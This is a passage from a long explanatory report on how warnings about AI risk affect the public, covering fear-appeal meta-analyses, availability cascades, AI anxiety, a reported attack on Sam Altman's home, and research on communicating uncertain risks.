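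Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt said that AI's capabilities might soon rival the "immense power of nuclear weapons". These people came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace workers barely moved. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the danger such warnings usually stress.

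The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so the change could partly reflect readers giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some questions also differed between the two surveys. Still, the packet's content seems to have mattered far more than human-like wording did in the other packets.

If a frightening message makes readers less confident in safety tests, it hasn't necessarily distorted their beliefs. METR and Cotra have doubts about current ways of assessing risk, so readers who had assumed that testing could prevent most harm may now be closer to the truth.

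People who had read the Doomsday packet also used slightly more human-like language when they described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which most statisticians would call weak. Such language also doesn't show that people hold a false belief, since they say that a car "doesn't want to start" without thinking that it has desires.

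The experiment measured what people think AI will do and who should be held responsible for it, but not what they think happens inside it. To find out whether warnings spread a false picture, researchers would have to test whether people who read them are more likely to believe, for example, that a model must become conscious before it can be dangerous. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative minds easier to imagine, but says that their specific role needs more research. The claim that warnings mislead people about how AI works is plausible but so far mostly untested.

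### How a warning gathers force

In experiments, people see a message once and in private. Outside the laboratory, they also see how many others believe it. This can start an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as more people repeat it.

Kuran and Sunstein, who described such cascades in 1999, gave two reasons why people join in. The first is informational, because people who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. The second is reputational, because people may repeat a view to win approval or keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Activists, journalists and companies can set off a cascade deliberately by publicising a memorable case. Repetition then makes the danger seem more likely, through the availability heuristic.

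A simple example shows how a cascade can mislead people who are all trying to be reasonable. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person privately gets a hint about it that is right 60% of the time. The first two people both get hints that it is real, and say so. A third person gets a hint that it isn't. If she trusts the other two as much as herself, the odds that the danger is real are

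(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5

or 60%, so she joins in despite her own evidence. Everyone after her reasons the same way. By the time ten people have raised the alarm, an outsider who takes them for ten independent witnesses will be about 98% sure. But only the first two hints ever affected what anyone said, and together they justify a confidence of about 69%.

In this example, the first two hints will both point to danger 36% of the time when it is real and 16% of the time when it is not, so false alarms would be less common than true ones but far from rare. Reassurance can cascade in the same way if the first two people happen to get comforting hints.

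Warning language may have increased after ChatGPT's release because of a cascade, or because journalists noticed that AI was becoming more powerful. Cascades can stay within groups whose members mostly hear from one another. This might help explain why concern about extinction rose so much among American liberals but hardly at all among conservatives, though nobody has tested the idea.

When a warning such as Jacob Coxon's spreads, it is useful to ask how many of the people repeating it had evidence of their own. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could compare Coxon's account with what they had seen at Anthropic, although colleagues who read the same arguments aren't fully independent. Most of the people behind the 164,000 reposts had nothing to compare it with, and neither did most of the people who replied that it was just marketing.

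## What fear does to attention, action and well-being

A person who believes a warning about AI might write to a legislator, stop reading the news or lie awake at night. Psychologists have tried for more than seventy years to predict which of these responses a frightening message will produce, mostly through experiments with messages about health.

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach began this work in 1953. According to the review *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. Some people stop paying attention. Some turn on the person giving the warning and reject the arguments. Others forget the message, lose interest or decide the threat isn't important. Later researchers tried to work out when people do these things and when they deal with the danger instead.

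### The extended parallel process model

The best-known answer is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes a sequence of judgements:

1. People judge the threat. They ask how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If either seems low, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat worries them, they judge their efficacy. They ask whether the recommended response works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
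3. If both answers are reassuring, they try to control the danger by following the recommendation.
4. If not, they try to control their fear instead, through denial, avoidance or anger at the sender.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives an example of the last step. Drivers who doubt that they can stop texting may persuade themselves that they can text safely, which makes them feel better but no less likely to crash.

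Witte and her colleagues later turned the model into a questionnaire with a simple score:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts action and a negative one predicts avoidance. Someone who rates the threat at 5 out of 5 and their efficacy at 2 scores −3. A more frightening message can't help this person, but a more convincing remedy might.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the most severe threat possible, and "everyone" includes the reader. The message is weaker on efficacy. The book's remedy is a worldwide halt, which might well work if governments agreed to it, but a nurse in Ohio can't negotiate a treaty. She can easily write to her senator, but she may doubt that it would make any difference. The model predicts that she will put the book down and think about something else. A senator's adviser has more influence, so the model predicts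 a better response from the policymakers whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly wants to reach.

"Learn AI or lose your job" describes a smaller threat, but learning is something a reader can start tonight. The model predicts that an office worker with free evenings will act on the message if she believes a course would protect her, and that a call-centre worker will avoid it if he has no time to study or suspects that the company will automate the whole department anyway.

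The model is easy to misuse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and carries on as normal stopped at the first step because the threat seemed remote, not because they are in denial. An observer who sees only apparent indifference can't tell whether the message was too frightening or unconvincing. A campaigner who assumes that every sceptic is secretly terrified won't learn that the argument needs work.

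### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Those on fear appeals mostly report an effect size called *d*:

d = (average with the fear appeal − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. The outcome is usually an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. A positive *d* means people moved towards what the message recommended.

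The main meta-analyses are Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), a critical re-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022).

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Overall effect of fear appeals (*d*) | Role of efficacy (*d*) |
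|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 8 to 24 studies for each efficacy estimate | 0.22 to 0.30 | Efficacy statements: 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 8 comparisons, behaviour only | 0.11, not significant | 0.31 when efficacy was high (6 comparisons) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 | 0.35 if the message said the response works, 0.18 if it didn't |

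(Witte and Allen reported correlations, which the table converts to *d*.)

These effects are real but modest. If *d* is 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal has about a 58% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two largest meta-analyses aren't independent, since they share an author and many studies.

Beyond a certain point, frightening people more doesn't seem to make a message more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers compared at least three levels of fear. High-fear messages did no better than moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, with an uncertainty range of −0.34 to 0.24). A campaigner who replaces a worrying message with a terrifying one is therefore probably causing more distress without persuading people any better.

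Fear can also rise without any change in behaviour. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined the results of 13 experiments involving 3,044 people. Threatening road-safety messages frightened drivers a great deal (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on laboratory measures of how they drove. Judging the messages by the audience's fear would therefore have overstated their effect on driving.

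### Does fear backfire when people feel helpless?

Researchers disagree about what happens when a message frightens people who don't believe they can do anything about the threat. Witte and Allen found that strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded that fear can make behaviour worse then, and advised health campaigners to work on efficacy instead. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, and concluded that they work.

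Researchers disagree partly about what counts as backfiring and partly about which studies to include. Witte and Allen measured defensiveness, but a smoker can resent an advertisement and still smoke less. Peters and his colleagues included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. This is the right design for testing Witte's model, but very few studies qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more and averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together. Someone can intend to floss and never do it, so their estimate is more precise but partly measures something other than behaviour.

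Some individual experiments do show fear failing or backfiring. Tannenbaum and colleagues list a study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, in which the stronger fear appeal had an effect of 1.40 when the message said that getting help was easy and −0.60 when it said that getting help was hard. Each comparison involved only 22 people. A much larger experiment on smoking by Wong and Cappella found an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low efficacy, so the frightening message neither helped nor harmed much when efficacy was low.

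Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that omitted efficacy from messages that undermined it. Even messages that cast doubt on the recommended response had a positive average effect (0.23). Messages that called the response difficult had an effect of 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence on difficult responses comes from only 575 people, but it gives little support for the idea that fear without hope usually makes people do the opposite of what the message asks.

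Helplessness probably weakens fear appeals and occasionally reverses them. Even when a message works on average, some people may react badly. In a 1954 experiment by Janis and Feshbach on the same list, a frightening message had an effect of −0.14 among less anxious students and −0.68 among more anxious ones. The more anxious group had only 51 students, so the second estimate is shaky, but campaigners still have reason to worry about such people.

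One of Bigsby and Albarracín's results fits the model poorly. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended response works, but not when they told people that they could carry it out. The researchers may have missed an effect, because two-thirds of the messages didn't address whether people could carry out the response, and only one suitable experiment varied the two kinds of information separately. If the result is right, though, a campaigner would persuade more people by explaining how calling a senator could help than by saying that the call takes two minutes.

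### Why health results may not carry over to AI

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one. But people can't protect themselves from a superintelligence individually. Many people have to demand a law, a government has to pass it, and other governments have to do something similar. Psychologists call the belief that a group can succeed together collective efficacy, and most fear-appeal experiments don't measure it.

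Fear-based messages have had smaller effects on environmental and social issues than on health. AI extinction is surely closer to an environmental issue than to a disease like tetanus. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social concerns, based on 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, estimated 0.24 for the same kind of topic. The lower estimate would give someone who saw the warning about a 52% chance of scoring higher than someone who didn't.

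The target of the threat may matter too. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, also on Tannenbaum and colleagues' list, a stronger threat to the listener's family changed attitudes in the recommended direction (0.84), a stronger threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and a stronger threat to the listener personally had a negative effect (−0.52). The experiment had only 80 participants, too few to settle the question, but its results fit the message tests in which appeals about children did well and appeals about extinction did badly.

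Health fear appeals were about twice as effective for things people do once (0.43) as for things they must keep doing (0.21). This is more encouraging for campaigners, since signing a petition or calling an office is a single act. But passing a law usually takes years, and nobody has shown that one frightening message keeps people involved for that long. In about 80% of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify, researchers measured the result on the same day as the message.

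Warnings about job losses are closer to health warnings, because a worker who retrains can benefit even if nobody else does. That may be why, in experiments, warnings about automation have made workers keener to retrain but haven't changed their politics.

### The climate evidence

Climate change is the closest well-studied comparison, because it is also a large, uncertain danger that individuals can't stop. *"Fear Won't Do It"*, a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, drew on two British studies of climate images. Frightening pictures attracted people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make it feel remote and too big to influence. Images that connected with everyday life were better at making people feel involved.

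The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The researchers mostly asked people how the pictures made them feel, and someone who feels powerless after seeing a picture of a flooded city may still vote for a carbon tax. But the paper's distinction between attention and involvement is useful, and later research supports it.

In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested a more specific idea, that dire warnings contradict some people's belief that the world is basically fair. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the catastrophic ending. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences that made the world seem either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical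 and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

These experiments are too small to prove that doom makes people deny climate change, though writers often cite them as proof. The result rests on a message affecting one kind of person differently from another, and differences of that sort in samples of 97 and 45 often disappear when researchers repeat the study with more people. The catastrophic article was also more frightening than the hopeful one and offered fewer solutions, so readers' sense that nothing could be done could explain the reaction as well as their belief in justice does.

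In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and an international team ran a much larger test, comparing eleven interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented alarming facts about climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage. It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention.

The team also gave people a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they finished paid for the planting of a real tree. No intervention increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, including the alarming message, which had increased sharing the most. Fatigue may explain some of the drop, since the control group had only read a passage from a novel before starting.

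The same could be true of AI, since reposting a warning like Jacob Coxon's takes about a second. But for a collective danger, an easy behaviour like sharing may sometimes matter more than an effortful one. Planting trees helps the climate directly, whereas almost everything an ordinary person can do about superintelligence involves influencing other people. Senators responded to Coxon's posts partly because so many people had shared them.

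Hopeful messages don't always work better than fearful ones. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in 2016 that optimistic news about carbon emissions made people less motivated to reduce them, because the danger seemed smaller. A message that AI companies have safety under control could have the same effect, whether or not it was true.

### Do people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death?

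Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to explain why extinction messages scored poorly. According to this theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and worldview. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore attract attention at first, but most people would then dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about extinction.

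The theory was well regarded for a long time. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and his colleagues covered 277 experiments and found fairly large effects. But published results can look more consistent than they should if researchers don't publish the experiments that fail. In the Many Labs 4 project, about twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment in which Americans write about their own death and then judge essays for and against the United States. They found no sign that thinking about death made people favour the pro-American essay, even when the original researchers had advised on the method.

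Supporters of the theory objected that the organisers had included laboratories with fewer participants than their own plan required. When the supporters excluded those laboratories and looked only at the versions with expert advice, they found the expected effect. The objection is fair, but an effect that depends on such choices isn't a secure basis for advising a campaign. In 2022, Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find the effect in new experiments registered in advance.

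More direct evidence comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection of fear appeals, 89 of which used the word "death". The theory predicts that mentioning death makes an appeal more effective when the recommended behaviour improves self-esteem, less effective when it threatens self-esteem, and more effective after a delay. The results supported none of these predictions.

One of their results hints that the theory may be right. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The margins of error barely overlap, and the difference would probably be significant on a standard test. But the messages also differed in topic and in what they recommended. Even the messages that mentioned death persuaded people on average, which would be unlikely if the public couldn't engage with death at all.

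Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other, more plausible explanations. The first is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. The second is that people engage better with things they can connect to their own lives. The researchers use this to explain why the 1983 film *The Day After* made people fear nuclear war, since audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. People have no comparable memories to connect to an AI takeover.

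Events have also weakened the claim that most people can't engage. According to the paper, searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low up to 2025. Less than a year after the paper appeared, Coxon's warning drew one of the largest audiences of any statement about AI. People's fear of death presumably hadn't changed, but something about the messenger, the timing or the summer's incidents overcame whatever had kept them away before.

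A proper test of the explanation would compare two messages about AI that people find equally believable and that offer equally clear remedies, but only one of which mentions death. If people avoided that one, the theory would have some support. The existing message tests compare extinction with jobs or children, so how familiar, believable and solvable the problem seems also varies.

### Anxiety about AI

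One in four Americans say AI makes them anxious, according to Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026). The survey links this anxiety to job security, privacy, climate change and existential dread, as well as to daily irritations such as trying to get past a customer-service chatbot to reach a human. Feelings that range from annoyance to terror are hard to combine into one number, and Thriveworks has a commercial reason to find widespread anxiety because it sells therapy.

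*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites a *New York Times* interview with Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who says fears about AI are now a regular part of her workday. She says she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that even clients outside the technology industry bring it up. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread".

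These accounts show that the distress exists and that some people want professional help with it, but not how common it is. People who see a therapist are more likely than others to be anxious already, and worries about AI in Silicon Valley are unlikely to be typical. Both therapists were also speaking in the weeks after Coxon's posts, when the subject was being widely discussed.

In 2025, Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, and Stephanie McNamara proposed the clinical term "AI replacement dysfunction" for distress about losing work to AI. The symptoms they describe include anxiety, insomnia and a lost sense of identity. It isn't an official diagnosis. The name might help some patients feel understood, but it could also label a reasonable worry about rent as a disorder, when the person may need work more than treatment.

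The effects on young people's plans could last longer than the anxiety. But the students who told King's College London that they would now choose a different subject were answering a hypothetical question about choosing again. Some may have been right, since young people in exposed occupations do face weaker hiring. Others may have been reacting to a forecast that its author has since softened. Enrolment figures and graduates' later careers would show which plans people changed and whether they benefited.

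None of this measures how messages affect well-being. Warnings can make people anxious about AI, but so can an employer that has stopped hiring or software that does a morning's work in a minute, so some of the anxiety would remain even if the campaigns stopped.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but they have mostly measured beliefs about AI rather than distress. In wider research on fear appeals, the 71 samples where researchers checked showed that people who saw the more frightening message reported much more fear (*d* = 1.00). The average person in that group was more afraid than about 84% of the comparison group. Almost all of this fear was measured shortly after people read or watched something, so it is unclear whether it fades within hours or returns with each new headline.

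A useful study would randomly assign people to read a strong AI warning, a milder one or something unrelated, then ask them over several weeks about their sleep, anxiety and plans. It would need to include teenagers, with proper safeguards, and people who were already anxious. It is reasonable to claim that extinction warnings damage the mental health of some individuals, such as the readers who wrote to Kat Tenbarge, but no one has yet measured the effect on the public.

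Climate research suggests what such a study might find. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. About 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said that their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing to respond were more distressed. The survey can't establish causation, but if young people are distressed partly because they think governments are failing to act, government action would help them more than gentler warnings.

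### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and allegedly threatened to burn it down, and police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the district attorney calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life".

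Most of the evidence about the man's motive comes from the authorities. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that opposed AI and its executives and discussed "our impending extinction". In it, he allegedly wrote that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted.

PauseAI, an AI safety group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI, told the Associated Press that he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group. It said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote on the forum in December, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him about calls for violence.

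According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the defence lawyer said in July that the accused man had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial, though the defence wasn't seeking it then. He has pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

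The two accounts are compatible. A person with psychosis can plan an attack, and can build a delusion from whatever frightening ideas are around. If the allegations are true, the case shows that a belief in extinction from AI can be among the reasons someone gives for violence. Campaigners would be wrong to say that their warnings could never play any role.

This doesn't show that the warnings caused the attack. He might have attacked someone else over another grievance if he had never heard of AI safety. In December 2024, a gunman killed the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare for reasons unrelated to fears of superintelligence. One case also can't show whether warnings make violence more common. To find out, researchers would need to compare rates of threats and attacks before and after major warnings, and account for anger about jobs, data centres and wealth.

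OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other insiders blamed "doomers" for inflaming people. They have a point about scale, because a message with a very large audience will foreseeably reach some people who are dangerously unwell. But the same is true of messages about immigration, abortion or climate change, and few people think everyone should therefore stop calling those problems serious. Altman's response was more balanced. Within hours of the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

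Some critics go further and argue that violence follows logically from the message. They ask why, if a few executives are about to kill everyone, it would be wrong to stop them by force. Such an attack would be wrong, and it also wouldn't reduce the danger. Burning a gate doesn't stop training at OpenAI, let alone at its competitors, and frightened legislators may become less willing to listen to anyone who shares the attacker's worries. The Future of Life Institute said after the attack that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate.

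Witte's model predicts that frightened people without a remedy will look away, so it explains little about violence. Jasmine Sun worried that people who see no effective way to object may turn to destructive methods. If she is right, a warning that offers people a believable, lawful way to respond would be safer as well as more persuasive, but nobody has tested whether offering one makes violence less likely.

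## What research says about informing people of uncertain risks

Most experiments on fear appeals measure whether people move towards what the message recommends. That makes sense for a tetanus vaccine, because doctors know it works. It makes less sense for AI, because well-informed people disagree about how dangerous it is and what to do about it. Some researchers therefore study how to help people reach their own conclusions about a risk.

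### Informing and persuading

Persuasion succeeds if the audience's attitudes or behaviour change in the intended direction, and Trippenbach and colleagues and Engagious judged their AI messages mainly by that standard. Informing people succeeds if they understand the evidence and make choices that fit their own values, so a patient who understands an operation and declines it is as much of a success as one who accepts. Medical researchers often judge their messages by understanding. For example, they test decision aids, which set out a treatment's benefits and harms, by asking patients what they know afterwards. In a 2017 Cochrane review of 105 trials, patients who used a decision aid scored about 13 points higher out of 100 on knowledge than those who didn't.

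The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has studied how to inform people about risks since the 1970s. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) cites his 1995 account of the stages that risk communicators go through. At first they think they only have to get the numbers right, then that they only have to tell people the numbers, and later that they have to explain them. They start treating the public as partners at a later stage still.

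Fischhoff and his colleagues developed a method in which researchers work out how experts think a hazard arises, interview ordinary people about the same hazard, and write about the gaps between the two that matter for a decision. They used it for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon decays quickly, and a contractor can usually fix the problem, but some people thought it contaminated a house permanently, which gave them little reason to test for it. People who read brochures based on the interviews remembered simple facts about as well as people who read a government brochure, but gave better advice when asked what a neighbour with a high reading should do.

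*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) that draws on Fischhoff's work, recommends choosing which facts to present by comparing the decisions people face with what they already believe. It also warns that people reject facts they think were filtered to manipulate them. Campaigners who test eighteen messages about AI start instead with what they want people to feel or do. An office worker deciding whether to retrain needs to know how hiring in her occupation has changed, and none of the slogans about AI and jobs would give her that information.

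Fischhoff also argues, in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), that experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know". A politician who doesn't know how weak the evidence is can't prepare for an opponent who does. But Fischhoff warns that experts can be so hesitant that other people's overstated claims win.

In 2020 Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter published five rules for communicating evidence in *Nature*. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise them:

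1. Inform people rather than trying to persuade them.
2. Offer balance, but avoid false balance. Describe benefits and harms, and say which way most of the evidence points.
3. Disclose uncertainties.
4. State the quality of the evidence.
5. Inoculate people against misinformation by correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

The first rule is awkward for campaigners, since a group that wants a treaty can't honestly claim to have no preference. Kerr and colleagues point out that a message could follow the other four rules and still openly recommend something. This approach would probably suit campaign groups best, but their experiments didn't test it.

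### Frequencies, denominators and time spans

In 1995 British women heard that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who study how people understand statistics, cite an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was accurate, but giving the absolute frequencies could have shown women that the extra risk was about one case in 7,000.

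The denominator used to state a risk also affects how large the risk seems. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Someone comparing risks should therefore use the same denominator for all of them.

A risk also needs a time span. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some students that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told others the chance over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips:

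1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1.1%

About 10% of the students who read the risk figure for one trip said they would use seat belts more, compared with 39% of those who read the lifetime figure. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade can likewise be stated as about 1% a year, if the risk is spread evenly. Neither version is neutral, and a voter choosing a government for four or five years might reasonably want to see both.

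People don't necessarily trust a message more because its numbers are clear. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of four vaccine message formats they found most trustworthy. About 28% chose the message that gave both the benefit and the harms as absolute risks, but 29% chose one that gave only the relative benefit and omitted the harms. The least popular, at 19%, combined a relative benefit with absolute harms. People apparently couldn't identify the most informative message by how trustworthy it seemed, so a campaigner who tests messages only for trust might choose one that leaves out the harms.

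### Ranges around a number

Communicators often worry that people will stop trusting a number if they hear how uncertain it is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

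Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal statement of uncertainty. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, however, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number (*d* = −0.15), and the verbal statement reduced it much more (−0.55). Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source (−0.03).

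The format of the range also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000. This wording didn't significantly reduce their trust in the number, but writing the same range as "±99,000" did, and so did giving the range without the central estimate. Adding the word "estimated" left trust unchanged, probably because readers didn't notice that it signalled uncertainty. The BBC then let the researchers vary a live news story about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" recognised that the number was less certain but trusted it just as much.

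When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. Someone who reads that estimates of extinction risk from AI run from under 1% to over 50% may therefore not notice how unusually wide that range is. A writer can fix this by saying plainly that experts disagree about whether the danger is remote or likely. The experiments used statistics measured by an official body, so readers may respond differently to a range of opinions about the future.

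### What people think "likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. David Budescu and his colleagues have repeatedly found that readers interpret these words as less extreme than intended, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%. The pattern recurred in a 2014 study covering 24 countries, and people's views about climate change also affected how they read the words.

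Budescu recommends printing the numbers beside the words. In a later experiment with 1,202 people, this brought readers closer to the intended meaning than words alone, but numbers alone worked just as well. People who saw numbers were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones and less likely to answer "50%", which often means that someone has no idea.

AI companies often describe risks in words without numbers. When Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", a reader of the headlines couldn't tell whether the estimated chance had gone from one in a million to one in a thousand or from 1% to 5%. The second change would worry most people far more. If the company can't justify a number, it could at least give the range the word is meant to cover.

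### Giving the other side

A two-sided message states the main evidence or argument against its claim as well as the evidence for it. Kerr and colleagues compared ordinary persuasive texts with versions they rewrote to follow the five rules. The rewritten texts gave both sides, but they also disclosed uncertainties and answered misunderstandings, so the experiments show only the combined effect of the five rules.

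In the first experiment, 1,959 British adults who hadn't yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of two texts about the vaccines. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service and called them "safe and effective". The balanced text gave trial results and the frequency of side effects. People trusted the two about equally. In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power station. They rated the balanced text slightly more trustworthy than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70 out of 7), and also rated its producers slightly more trustworthy (4.63 against 4.35).

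People who already doubted the vaccines or disliked nuclear power trusted the balanced texts more than the persuasive ones and mentally argued with them less. Enthusiasts trusted both versions, although the strongest supporters of vaccination found the persuasive one slightly more trustworthy. If the same is true of AI, a warning that acknowledges the counter-evidence would do the most good among people who think the danger is hype, the group campaigners find hardest to reach.

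But people who read the persuasive text about nuclear power supported the new station more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their text less. A campaigner would call that a success, but it should worry a civil servant whose job is to inform the public, because people formed a view from information they found less trustworthy. The study can't show which group's support was closer to what the evidence justified.

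A writer who mentions an objection should usually say what they think of it. In a 1999 review of many experiments, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments. Messages that mentioned the arguments without answering them tended to do worse.

Stating that evidence is weak has a drawback too. In an experiment on eye protection against COVID-19, described in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, people who read that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, and were less likely to say they would wear the protection, than people who read that it was high quality. That seems the right response to weak evidence, but it is a problem for anyone whose success depends on how many people buy the protection.

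### Answering misconceptions in advance

Correcting a false claim before people hear it is sometimes called prebunking. In 2017 van der Linden and his colleagues tested it on 2,167 Americans. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree about human-caused global warming raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Reading about a petition that 31,000 scientists had supposedly signed against the idea lowered the estimates by about 9 points. When people read both messages, the effects almost cancelled out.

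A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the 20-point gain. A longer warning that also explained what was wrong with this petition, whose listed signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, preserved nearly two-thirds.

Prebunking works best when one side is clearly wrong, as it was about the petition. Writers can safely correct the idea that an AI system must be conscious before it can be dangerous, or that somebody has measured the chance of extinction. But the claim that warnings are marketing is partly true of some companies, so a campaigner who treats it as misinformation would be teaching people to ignore a reasonable argument. According to Kerr and colleagues, no earlier study had checked whether prebunking affects how trustworthy people find the message that contains it.

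### Saying what people can do

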